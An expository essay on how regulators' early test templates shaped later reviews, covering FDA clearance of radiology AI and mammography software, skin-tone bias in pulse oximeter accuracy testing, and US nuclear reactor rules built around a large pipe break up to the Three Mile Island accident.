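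FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) turned the requirements from this review into 21 CFR 892.2080. The regulation says makers must show "effective triage", such as a shorter time until the chosen clinicians review the images, and test the algorithm on its own with enough cases from important subgroups. They do not have to measure time to treatment, disability or deaths. The regulation names no disease or body part, and fewer than half of the 67 triage products that Youssef and colleagues found were for the brain. The link between saving minutes and improving health is unusually well established for strokes but may be much weaker for other conditions.

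FDA listed among the risks that an alert about one patient could delay the reading of another's scan. The special controls address this risk only through general testing and labelling, and do not require anyone to measure how long unflagged patients wait. FDA also concluded that a clot missed by the software adds no risk, because the radiologist will read the scan as usual. That assumes radiologists read just as quickly and carefully when they receive no alert. Viz.ai did not run a reader study, on the grounds that the software gives no diagnosis.

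Researchers have since tested this kind of software in working hospitals. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) reports a randomized trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area, which switched the software on at different times. Patients began clot-removal treatment about 11 minutes sooner after arriving, though their hospital stays did not get significantly shorter. By the estimate FDA used, 11 minutes is worth about six or seven weeks of healthy life, but it is much less than the earlier figure of 51 minutes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the hospitals and patients were different, but the trial suggests that how much earlier a message arrives is a poor guide to how much earlier treatment will start.

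### The first generation of mammography software

FDA first approved software to help read mammograms in 1998, twenty years before Transpara. The software, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, marked possible cancers on a mammogram. It went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

The evidence was mainly about what the software could detect. *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000) examined earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer. The software marked 77% of the spots where a panel judged that the original radiologist had missed something worth acting on. It seemed to follow that radiologists with the software would miss far fewer cancers. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using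 such software on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists recalled about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily have been chance, and overall accuracy was lower with the software.

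*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) largely answered the possible objection that these were early versions, used on film by people still learning how to work with them. It compared about 496,000 digital mammography examinations that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used the software.

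Both studies were observational, and the software did better in a carefully organized randomized trial in Britain. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reported that one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it found 199. Britain normally has two people read each mammogram, and the United States has one. So the software could replace the second reader in Britain, with slightly more recalls, and still add little or nothing for a US radiologist working alone.

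In January 2020 FDA moved these products from class III to class II, which opened the 510(k) route to newcomers. The Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) records that a commenter asked FDA to make companies collect performance data after sale, to compare with the results submitted for clearance. FDA refused because it had regulated the products for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies and had seen no signal that they were necessary. In the previous ten years it had received no reports of problems with the products, and it knew of only one recall, of a product that its maker had distributed without approval. The order mentions neither Fenton's study nor Lehman's.

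As with the retinal products, problem reports are little help here, because nobody files one when software works as designed but fails to improve anyone's accuracy. By 2020 the relevant evidence had been in leading medical journals for years, so this is a stronger case of a persistent blind spot than anything in the history of the retinal products.

The test did improve in one respect. The 2020 special controls require a maker to show that the software improves readers' performance, not only that it can mark cancers, as was once enough. FDA had already been moving towards reader studies in its 2012 guidance. However, a reader study doesn't answer the question Fenton and Lehman raised about what happens in clinics.

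### Better software and better trials

The best answer so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of the software Transpara. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, most mammograms were read by one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores were read by two.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång and colleagues, 2023) reported the trial's first safety analysis, after about 80,000 women had been screened. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, and radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily better, because some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which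 are found between screenings and are often cancers that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was within the range of chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, which the trial was designed to test.

This is far better evidence than FDA had in 2018, but it doesn't fully apply to American clinics. FDA cleared Transpara as an aid for a radiologist reading a mammogram, and US screening normally has no second reader whose time the software could save. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

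*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) tested another arrangement, again in Sweden. In this prospective but not randomized study, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. One radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did. FDA did not have to ask for either Swedish study, because screening programmes had their own reasons to want the evidence, above all a shortage of radiologists.

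ScreenPoint claimed that Transpara was equivalent to a wrist-fracture detector, which looks odd, but it still tested Transpara on mammograms, and independent researchers later tested it on a whole population. An odd predicate is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad. ImageChecker had no predicate and passed the strictest kind of review, yet products of its type brought no measurable benefit in US practice. The choice of what to measure seems to have mattered more than the legal route.

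### What the public record leaves out

Few products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13 of the 98 products they reviewed, and prospective randomized trials for two. Fifty-six of the 98 public summaries left out how the maker determined the correct answer for each test image, and without that information a reported sensitivity is hard to interpret.

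*Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports on a broader audit of 903 AI devices of all kinds that FDA had authorized by August 2024. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and his colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of the devices, or 56%. For almost a quarter, the maker stated that it had not done one, and the remaining summaries did not say. Fewer than a third of the studies gave any information on results or patients by sex.

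These audits rely on public summaries, which are much shorter than the files FDA reviews. A number missing from a summary may be in the confidential part of the file, but that makes little difference to a hospital choosing a product or a researcher looking for a shared blind spot.

Recall numbers look more reassuring, but they are weak evidence either way. Siontis and his colleagues counted 43 recalled devices, just under 5%, on average 1.2 years after authorization. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined the predicate networks of products from 2019 to 2021 and found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. They were still worried, because more than a third of the products had a predicate without any AI, and because the AI's task often changed between generations of radiology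 software. The low numbers count against the idea that these chains of predicates regularly lead to obvious disasters, but they would also be low if the software's misses were going unnoticed.

Metal-on-metal hip implants show how badly a chain can go wrong. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traces DePuy's ASR XL through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy obtained clearance without a clinical trial of the new implant. Surgeons had stopped using some of its distant metal-on-metal ancestors because they failed so often, but those devices still counted as links in the chain. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, when about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2016 FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips. An important difference is that most diagnostic AI products have had at least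 some testing on images of the disease in question. However, their failures can be harder to notice because they leave no worn metal in a patient's body.

### The case for predicates, and a limit to it

The main defence of the 510(k) route is that it saves time, and some data support this. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that, among the 168 AI devices FDA authorized in 2024, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request. If ScreenPoint had taken the De Novo route, it would probably have run much the same reader study and waited longer for a decision.

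The paper also shows that makers compare new products with recent ones rather than with the first in a family. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one new device that year. This helps keep comparisons up to date, but it also means that products can move far from the first one in small steps, each of which looks reasonable compared with the last.

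In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, petitioned FDA to go further and partially exempt four types of software from 510(k) review: triage software, software that marks abnormalities, software that characterizes possible cancers, and software that does both detection and diagnosis. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's complaint that current rules are "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". A maker's earlier clearance would have counted as evidence that it knew how to develop such products. In return, the maker would have monitored them after sale and, as the American College of Radiology noted in its comments, supplied them only to sites that trained their users.

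On 1 April 2026, FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that a past clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the methods behind the cleared product. FDA also said that collecting suitable images and establishing the right answers for one disease may not prepare a company to do so for another.

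According to its own files, FDA had over several years put every 510(k) under one of these product codes on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. This is perhaps the best available evidence that 510(k) review is more than a formality, because reviewers kept finding faults that experienced companies had missed. It also suggests that the template is hard to follow correctly.

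The refusal is in slight tension with FDA's earlier decisions. In 2018 the agency accepted that moving from wrist fractures to breast cancer raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In 2026 it stressed how much changes from one disease to another. The two positions are compatible if the predicate determines which questions to ask and the maker has to answer them again for each product. FDA seems to see it this way, and this is a reasonable way to use a template as long as the questions are the right ones.

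A second contrast, between FDA's response to Harrison.ai and its 2020 reliance on an absence of reports, is harder to explain away. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. FDA disagreed, pointing out that a radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and may not learn the truth before the error has done harm. But if users can't readily see errors, the absence of reports was never good evidence that the older mammography software worked.

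Most of the public comments on the petition opposed it. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that US patients are harmed by getting new products later than patients elsewhere. The delay does harm them if the products work, but the petition would have left it largely to the makers to determine whether they do.

### Changing a product without a new review

FDA suggested that Harrison.ai use predetermined change control plans instead. These plans help makers who may want to retrain an AI model several times a year but would otherwise have to submit a new 510(k) for any significant change.

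An update of Transpara shows how this works without a plan. When ScreenPoint wanted to add support for images from Fujifilm machines and improve detection, it submitted version 1.5.0 to the FDA as a new device, with the previous version as its predicate. It tested the software on a new set of mammograms. According to Innolitics, it did no new study with radiologists and relied on the one it had done for version 1.3.0.

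With a plan, a company could submit the Fujifilm change for review along with the original product. The company would specify which images it will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests it will run and what results the new version must achieve. If the new version passes the tests, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the company wants a change the plan does not cover, the ordinary rules apply. In its clearance letters, FDA cites section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the plans this effect.

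The plans permit much less than the exemption Harrison.ai wanted, because FDA sees the test before the company uses it. They also give a company a reason to write down a pass mark before it knows its results. But they can keep a flawed test in use longer. If the original study could not detect some kind of error and the plan repeats its method, the company may release several new versions without anyone outside the company reconsidering the method. A plan could help correct the first review by including checks on results from real clinics, but that depends on what the maker proposes and FDA demands.

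By law, a competitor that names the product as its predicate must compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, leaving out any changes made under the plan. This keeps versions that no regulator has seen out of the chain of equivalence, but it also means that a newcomer only has to match the old version, even if the first company has greatly improved its software. So far this affects a minority of products. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 authorizations from 2024, including 15 in radiology.

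## Pulse oximeters: an accuracy test that hid errors on dark skin

The FDA's rules for diagnostic software set no minimum score, but makers of pulse oximeters have worked to a numerical error limit for years. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen or a hospital bed. Many oximeters read slightly too high on dark skin, so a patient who is short of oxygen can get a normal reading. These devices passed the accuracy test because it combined the errors for all test subjects into one figure.

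### How the device gets its number

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared and less red light than haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, so the device can isolate the signal from the arteries by comparing the light at the height of the pulse with the light between beats. It calculates the ratio of red to infrared light at both moments, then divides one ratio by the other.

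This calculation should cancel out anything that absorbs a steady amount of light, including melanin, the pigment in skin. According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, it doesn't do so completely. One possible reason is that an ordinary red LED emits a band of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that passes through dark skin is a little redder than the light that passes through pale skin.

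Makers determine by experiment how to convert the final ratio into a percentage. They lower volunteers' blood oxygen, record the ratio and test their blood to measure the true saturation. The resulting calibration curve goes into every unit they sell. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the curve will fit light skin best.

The accuracy test uses the same procedure on a new group of healthy adults. They breathe gas with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls in steps from 100% to about 70%. At each step, staff draw blood from a catheter in an artery, and a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures the true saturation.

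Testing on healthy people makes sense because they can tolerate a brief shortage of oxygen and provide readings across the whole range. Intensive care patients would be more realistic, but *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) found a saturation of 92% or less in only 16% of blood samples from such patients. The drawback is that healthy volunteers don't have the poor finger circulation that often makes oximeters less reliable in very ill people.

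The groups were also small, and few of the early volunteers had dark skin. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a 2024 systematic review, found eight laboratory studies published between 1976 and 2023, with 438 volunteers in all. Only three of the eight assessed skin tone.

### From a laboratory method to a standard

The method became part of a formal standard in 1992, when the American standards body ASTM published the first edition of F1415. Committees revised it in 2000, turned it into an international standard in 2005 and renumbered it ISO 80601-2-61 in 2011. The 2017 edition still set no requirement for the volunteers' skin colour.

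FDA's 2013 guidance, *Pulse Oximeters*, added a minimum number of dark-skinned volunteers but otherwise relied on the 2011 ISO method. It recommended at least ten healthy volunteers and 200 pairs of readings, each consisting of an oximeter reading and a blood measurement. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". The error limit was 3 percentage points for finger clips and 3.5 for ear clips and for sensors that measure reflected light. The guidance was not binding, but makers could learn from it what FDA expected in an application for 510(k) clearance.

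The FDA based the 15% on census figures for race, which are a poor guide to skin colour, and did not define "darkly pigmented". Most makers then sorted their volunteers into two or three groups, such as light, medium and dark, without a standard colour scale.

The guidance also let a company that built an already cleared oximeter into a monitor cite the earlier clearance instead of doing an accuracy study. The company only had to show that the monitor displayed the oximeter's readings unchanged. This avoided needless repetition if the original test was sound, but any error on dark skin carried over to the new product.

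### What a pooled error conceals

The error limit applies to the root-mean-square error, which the standard calls Arms:

Arms = √(sum of all squared errors ÷ number of paired readings)

Each error is the oximeter's reading minus the true saturation. Squaring the errors stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling each other and gives large errors extra weight. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an Arms of 3 means about 68% of readings are within 3 percentage points of the true saturation.

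Suppose a maker tests ten volunteers and takes the same number of readings from each. The eight with light skin have a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, and the two with dark skin have one of 3.5. The pooled figure is

√[(8 × 1.5² + 2 × 3.5²) ÷ 10] = √4.25 ≈ 2.1.

The oximeter comfortably meets a limit of 3, although it would fail if the maker tested it only on people like the second group. The error for those two volunteers could rise to 6 points before the pooled figure exceeded 3. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers helps only a little, because even if they made up a quarter of the group, their error could reach 5.4 points without putting the pooled figure over the limit.

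Reporting Arms separately for each group would expose a gap this large, but it can miss a smaller one that still matters. For example, an oximeter's readings might have random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On light skin the readings are right on average, so Arms is 2.5. On dark skin they average 1.5 points too high, which raises Arms to √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9, and the oximeter still passes for both groups.

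Suppose a clinic sends home anyone with a reading above 94%. Among patients whose true saturation is 92%, it would wrongly send home about 21% of those with light skin and 42% of those with dark skin. A small average shift in readings doubles the rate of missed cases because so many patients are close to the threshold.

Martin and colleagues found this pattern in 903 intensive care patients, on whom they tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had lent to people with Covid-19 for home use. The models read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin. The root-mean-square error (Arms) showed no consistent difference by skin tone. But when the true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged across models from 1% to 27% on light skin and from 8% to 62% on dark skin.

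Their results also show that the upward shift made some readings on dark skin more accurate, because all five models read too low when saturation was high. Darker-skinned patients therefore had fewer false alarms. The harm is concentrated among people who are short of oxygen.

### Thirty years of warnings

In a 1990 study of patients on ventilators, Jubran and Tobin found that an oximeter reading of 92% reliably indicated adequate oxygen in white patients, but that Black patients needed a reading of about 95% for the same assurance. In 2005 Bickler and colleagues showed a similar bias in healthy volunteers in the laboratory. When true saturation was between 60% and 70%, three common oximeters overestimated it by an average of about 3.6 points on dark skin and 0.4 on light skin. The same group later confirmed that the bias was largest at saturations below 80%.

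Sleep Review, a trade magazine, credits these warnings, in reports going back to the 1990s, with the skin-colour recommendation in FDA's 2013 guidance. But FDA changed who took part in the test without changing how makers scored it. It asked for plots of each volunteer's errors, so a reviewer could have looked for a difference between skin colours. But with two dark-skinned volunteers, nobody could have told a fault in the device from a peculiarity of two people. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a *Lancet Global Health* commission, makes the same criticism.

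Makers were also slow to report the diversity of their test subjects. Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues examined 767 public clearance summaries for oximeters. They described reporting on diversity after 2013 as "low but improving", according to Healio's *Diversity in pulse oximeter clearance summaries increases after 2013 FDA guidance* (2025).

In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, the study that finally changed FDA's approach. They used hospital records of patients who had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. The records covered about 10,000 patients, from the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020 and from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers looked at oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor,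 and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

| Records | Low oxygen missed, Black patients | Low oxygen missed, white patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The study's size only partly explains its impact. Sjoding and colleagues looked at readings on which doctors might decide to do nothing, whereas Bickler's figures were for saturations so low that a doctor would be treating the patient anyway. Sjoding's team also counted missed cases, which are easier to grasp than an average bias. They published during a pandemic, and the Star Tribune recalls an outcry because oximeter readings helped determine who received care, including a hospital bed. But Jubran and Tobin had already shown the problem at ordinary clinical readings, so the evidence the FDA lacked before 2020 was mostly about scale.

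Reports of harm had not alerted the agency. It searched 12,248 reports about oximeters from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 101 that might involve an inaccurate reading. Three of those identified the patient as African American, and three mentioned skin colour. As with the retinal software, users seldom discover a falsely reassuring result, and a single case can't show that skin colour caused the error.

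The FDA warned doctors and patients in February 2021, two months after the study appeared. Its advisers met in November 2022 and again in February 2024 to discuss a new test.

### A test that compares skin tones

FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would replace the 2013 guidance. The main change is a separate limit on the difference in average error between people with lighter and darker skin. The difference would have to be under 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and under 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The overall Arms would still have to be below 3, but that limit would now apply to every type of sensor.

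| | 2013 guidance | Proposal to advisers, February 2024 | Draft guidance, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 10 | 24 | 150 |
| Paired readings | 200 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Share with dark skin | 15%, and at least 2 people | 25% | 25% |
| Limit on the difference between skin tones | None | On the estimated difference | On the difference, with 95% confidence |

If all the errors in the ten-volunteer example were overestimates of a constant size, the two groups would differ by 2 points. The oximeter would fail the new limit at saturations above 85% but could still pass at lower ones.

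The draft would also require companies that use another company's oximeter to supply the clinical studies that support their product, rather than the earlier clearance numbers alone.

Martin and colleagues think the limits may be too loose, because differences of up to 1.5 points were associated with large differences in missed cases in their study. But the limit is stricter than it looks, because oximeters must meet it with statistical confidence, and one with a true difference close to 1.5 points would usually fail.

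### The case against the larger trial

Manufacturers objected most to the number of volunteers. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, called FDA's figure of 150 "arbitrary", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The association said FDA had based the number on data from an oximeter of borderline quality, and pointed out that the ISO committee had settled on 24.

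A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose an oximeter's average error varies among people with the same skin tone, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 24 volunteers in three equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 1.5 points. A study that small would often fail to show that the difference was below the limit, even for an oximeter with no bias. With 150 volunteers, the margin falls to about 0.6. But if the error varies only half as much between people, 24 volunteers give a margin of about 0.7, which may be enough. The draft also allows a maker to adjust the sample size as data come in, which could reduce the expense of testing better devices.

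A harder problem is deciding who has dark skin. Makers have often used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb et al., 2024) compared judging skin by eye on that scale with measuring it by instrument. The test groups for all 11 oximeters met FDA's 15% share when judged by eye, but nine fell short when measured by instrument. FDA's draft therefore calls for both an instrument reading and a visual rating on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones. It is still unclear where to measure, because most oximeters sit on fingers, which are often much paler than the forehead.

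Performance also varies between oximeter models. Leeb and colleagues found worse performance on the darkest skin in nine of their 11 models. Of two earlier hospital studies with about 400 patients each, one found more bias on darker skin and the other found no effect. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one maker's devices, criticises Sjoding and colleagues for pooling readings from several manufacturers. Their records also gave patients' race rather than their skin colour, and saturation can change in the ten minutes between a reading and a blood test. These are reasons to doubt any single figure for the size of the bias and to test every model separately, as the draft would require.

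There is less evidence about how the errors affect patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, but found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about the effect on their health.

FDA still listed its proposal as a draft, "not for implementation", in April 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version since. The 2013 guidance took more than five years to go from draft to final. The international committee published the third edition of its standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April 2026 as well. The new edition requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the maximum Arms and requires manufacturers to determine the difference in bias between skin tones. At least one large manufacturer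 has also acted without waiting for FDA's final version. In 2026 Medtronic announced clearance of a new oximeter processor that it had designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

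## Nuclear reactors: safety rules built around one large pipe break

Nobody can melt down a power reactor just to test its safety, so the first reviewers of civilian reactors had to choose an accident and calculate what it would do. For the water-cooled reactors that came to dominate the industry, they chose the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. US rules still rely heavily on that choice. In 1979, a much smaller leak at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor whose designers had prepared it for the large break.

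### The maximum credible accident

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It judged each application separately because designs varied greatly and engineers had little experience with them, as Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each applicant described the "maximum credible accident" for its own reactor. According to a later NRC paper, applicants made widely different assumptions about how much radioactive material would escape and what dose was acceptable.

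The AEC responded with a common method, which became its 1962 siting rule, 10 CFR Part 100. In its paper on the proposed rule, the AEC defined the maximum credible accident as the one with the most hazardous release among all accidents with a credible chance of happening in a reactor's lifetime. The reactor's design and location had to protect the public from "undue hazard" even if that accident happened.

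The size of the standard release was partly a guess. The assumptions, described in an October 1960 letter to the AEC's chairman, were that all of the noble gases in the fuel, half of the halogens (mainly iodine) and 1% of the solids would enter the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, and then slowly leak out. The letter described the reasoning as "admittedly loose". It came mainly from the fact that reviewers could not convince themselves that a core could never lose its coolant, and given that doubt, a pessimistic guess was sensible.

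At research reactors, people had worried most about a sudden surge in power. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of the period, explains that commercial designs limited how quickly power could rise, so attention moved to a loss of coolant, probably through a broken pipe. This made sense for reactors cooled by water under high pressure, but an early commenter complained that the draft siting criteria could not be applied to any other kind of reactor.

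### Relying on emergency cooling

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first producing 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power. Without cooling, the fuel eventually melts. Experts were confident that the containment buildings of small early plants would hold even if the fuel melted. But by the late 1960s, utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. General Electric (GE) sold the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963, and by the time it started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units.

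In 1966 reviewers realised that a melted core in one of these large plants might break through the containment. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two proposed remedies. Some of the AEC's outside advisers wanted stronger containment and more varied safety systems. GE wanted to make the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core when normal coolant escapes, so reliable that designers could assume it would work. GE also argued that the AEC's standard accidents left out small mishaps that could become serious. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements as far as GE wanted, but it accepted heavier reliance on emergency cooling.

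This shift is visible in the General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for a plant. Under the 1965 draft, containment had to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. The final version of 1971 defined a loss-of-coolant accident as a pipe break of any size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring out of both ends. In that version, the AEC openly made its early reviews the template for later ones by setting minimum requirements for water-cooled plants like the ones it had already permitted and offering guidance for other types.

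The AEC also listed problems it had not yet solved, including which break sizes to consider and how a shared fault might disable several backup systems at once. It expected to revise the criteria as it solved these problems. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, still included this list in August 2026.

### The 1974 rule

Tests soon cast doubt on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model core 9 inches long (a real one is 12 feet), let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had predicted this result. To avoid licensing delays, the AEC quickly issued interim requirements in June 1971. After protests, it held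 hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

The final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, took effect in 1974. It requires an applicant to calculate the effects of breaks of different sizes and locations, and to show that the fuel's cladding (the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium) would stay within three limits.

| What the applicant calculates | Limit | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
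| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) | Prevent a runaway reaction between metal and steam |
| Cladding oxidation | 17% of the original thickness | Keep the tubes from becoming brittle and shattering |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce | Limit the amount of explosive gas |

The fuel must also keep a shape that coolant can flow through, and the plant must be able to cool it for as long as necessary. Appendix K to the same regulations prescribes much of the calculation. The applicant must assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that decay heat is 20% higher than in a 1971 draft standard, and that the most important single piece of emergency equipment has failed. For some breaks, the applicant must also assume that the first emergency water is lost, as most of it was in Idaho.

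The rule covers small breaks as well as large ones, but the calculation assigns no probability to any break. It also assumes that the emergency equipment will work apart from one failure, and it doesn't account for an operator who misreads the instruments and turns the cooling down.

### What the probabilities showed

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major accident was. His team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths to disaster gives an estimate of the total risk. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

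Estimating how often each kind of accident happens can change a reviewer's priorities. Suppose small leaks happen once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and large breaks once in 10,000, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 after either. Small leaks then cause ten times as many core melts as large breaks. Shared faults can matter just as much. Two pumps that each fail independently one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000. If a fire also knocks out both pumps one time in 1,000, a double failure becomes 11 times as likely.

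Many experts had assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million per reactor per year. Rasmussen's draft report of August 1974 put it at one in 17,000. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean a meltdown about every 17 years instead of every 1,000. According to Wellock, the main contributors were small leaks, human error and shared faults rather than the accidents designers had concentrated on. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* or WASH-1400, came out that October.

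Regulators had reasons to be wary of the new method. One estimate from the 1960s put major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while another implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one. GE later calculated that the odds of one kind of failed emergency shutdown were less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. WASH-1400 also had flawed calculations, and its summary compared uncertain reactor estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In January 1979, about two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

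### Three Mile Island, step by step

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, in the plant's second reactor.

1. Pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's own cooling water heated up, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds.
2. The relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.
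3. About two minutes in, emergency cooling started automatically, as designed.
4. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and thought there was too much water in the system. In fact, steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training had taught them not to let it fill up, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle.
5. The main coolant pumps began to shake as steam mixed with the water, and over the next hour and a half the operators turned them off. The top of the core was soon above the water. The cladding overheated and reacted with steam, producing hydrogen.
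6. After more than two hours, someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By the time experts understood what had happened and flooded the core, the damage was irreparable. Later examination showed that about half the core had melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, reported that October that the NRC had paid "insufficient attention" to leaks of this size and to how likely they were, and had focused mostly on large breaks. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck valve didn't explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve.

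In the *Attitudes and Practices* part of its report, the commission traced this to a natural question about the worst possible equipment failure. Regulators and companies studied the break of a huge pipe so thoroughly that "a preoccupation developed", along with a belief that anyone who could control a large break need not worry about smaller ones. But handling a large break doesn't show that a plant can handle a small one, because a large break happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, while a small one may unfold over hours, leaving time for people to help or to make things worse.

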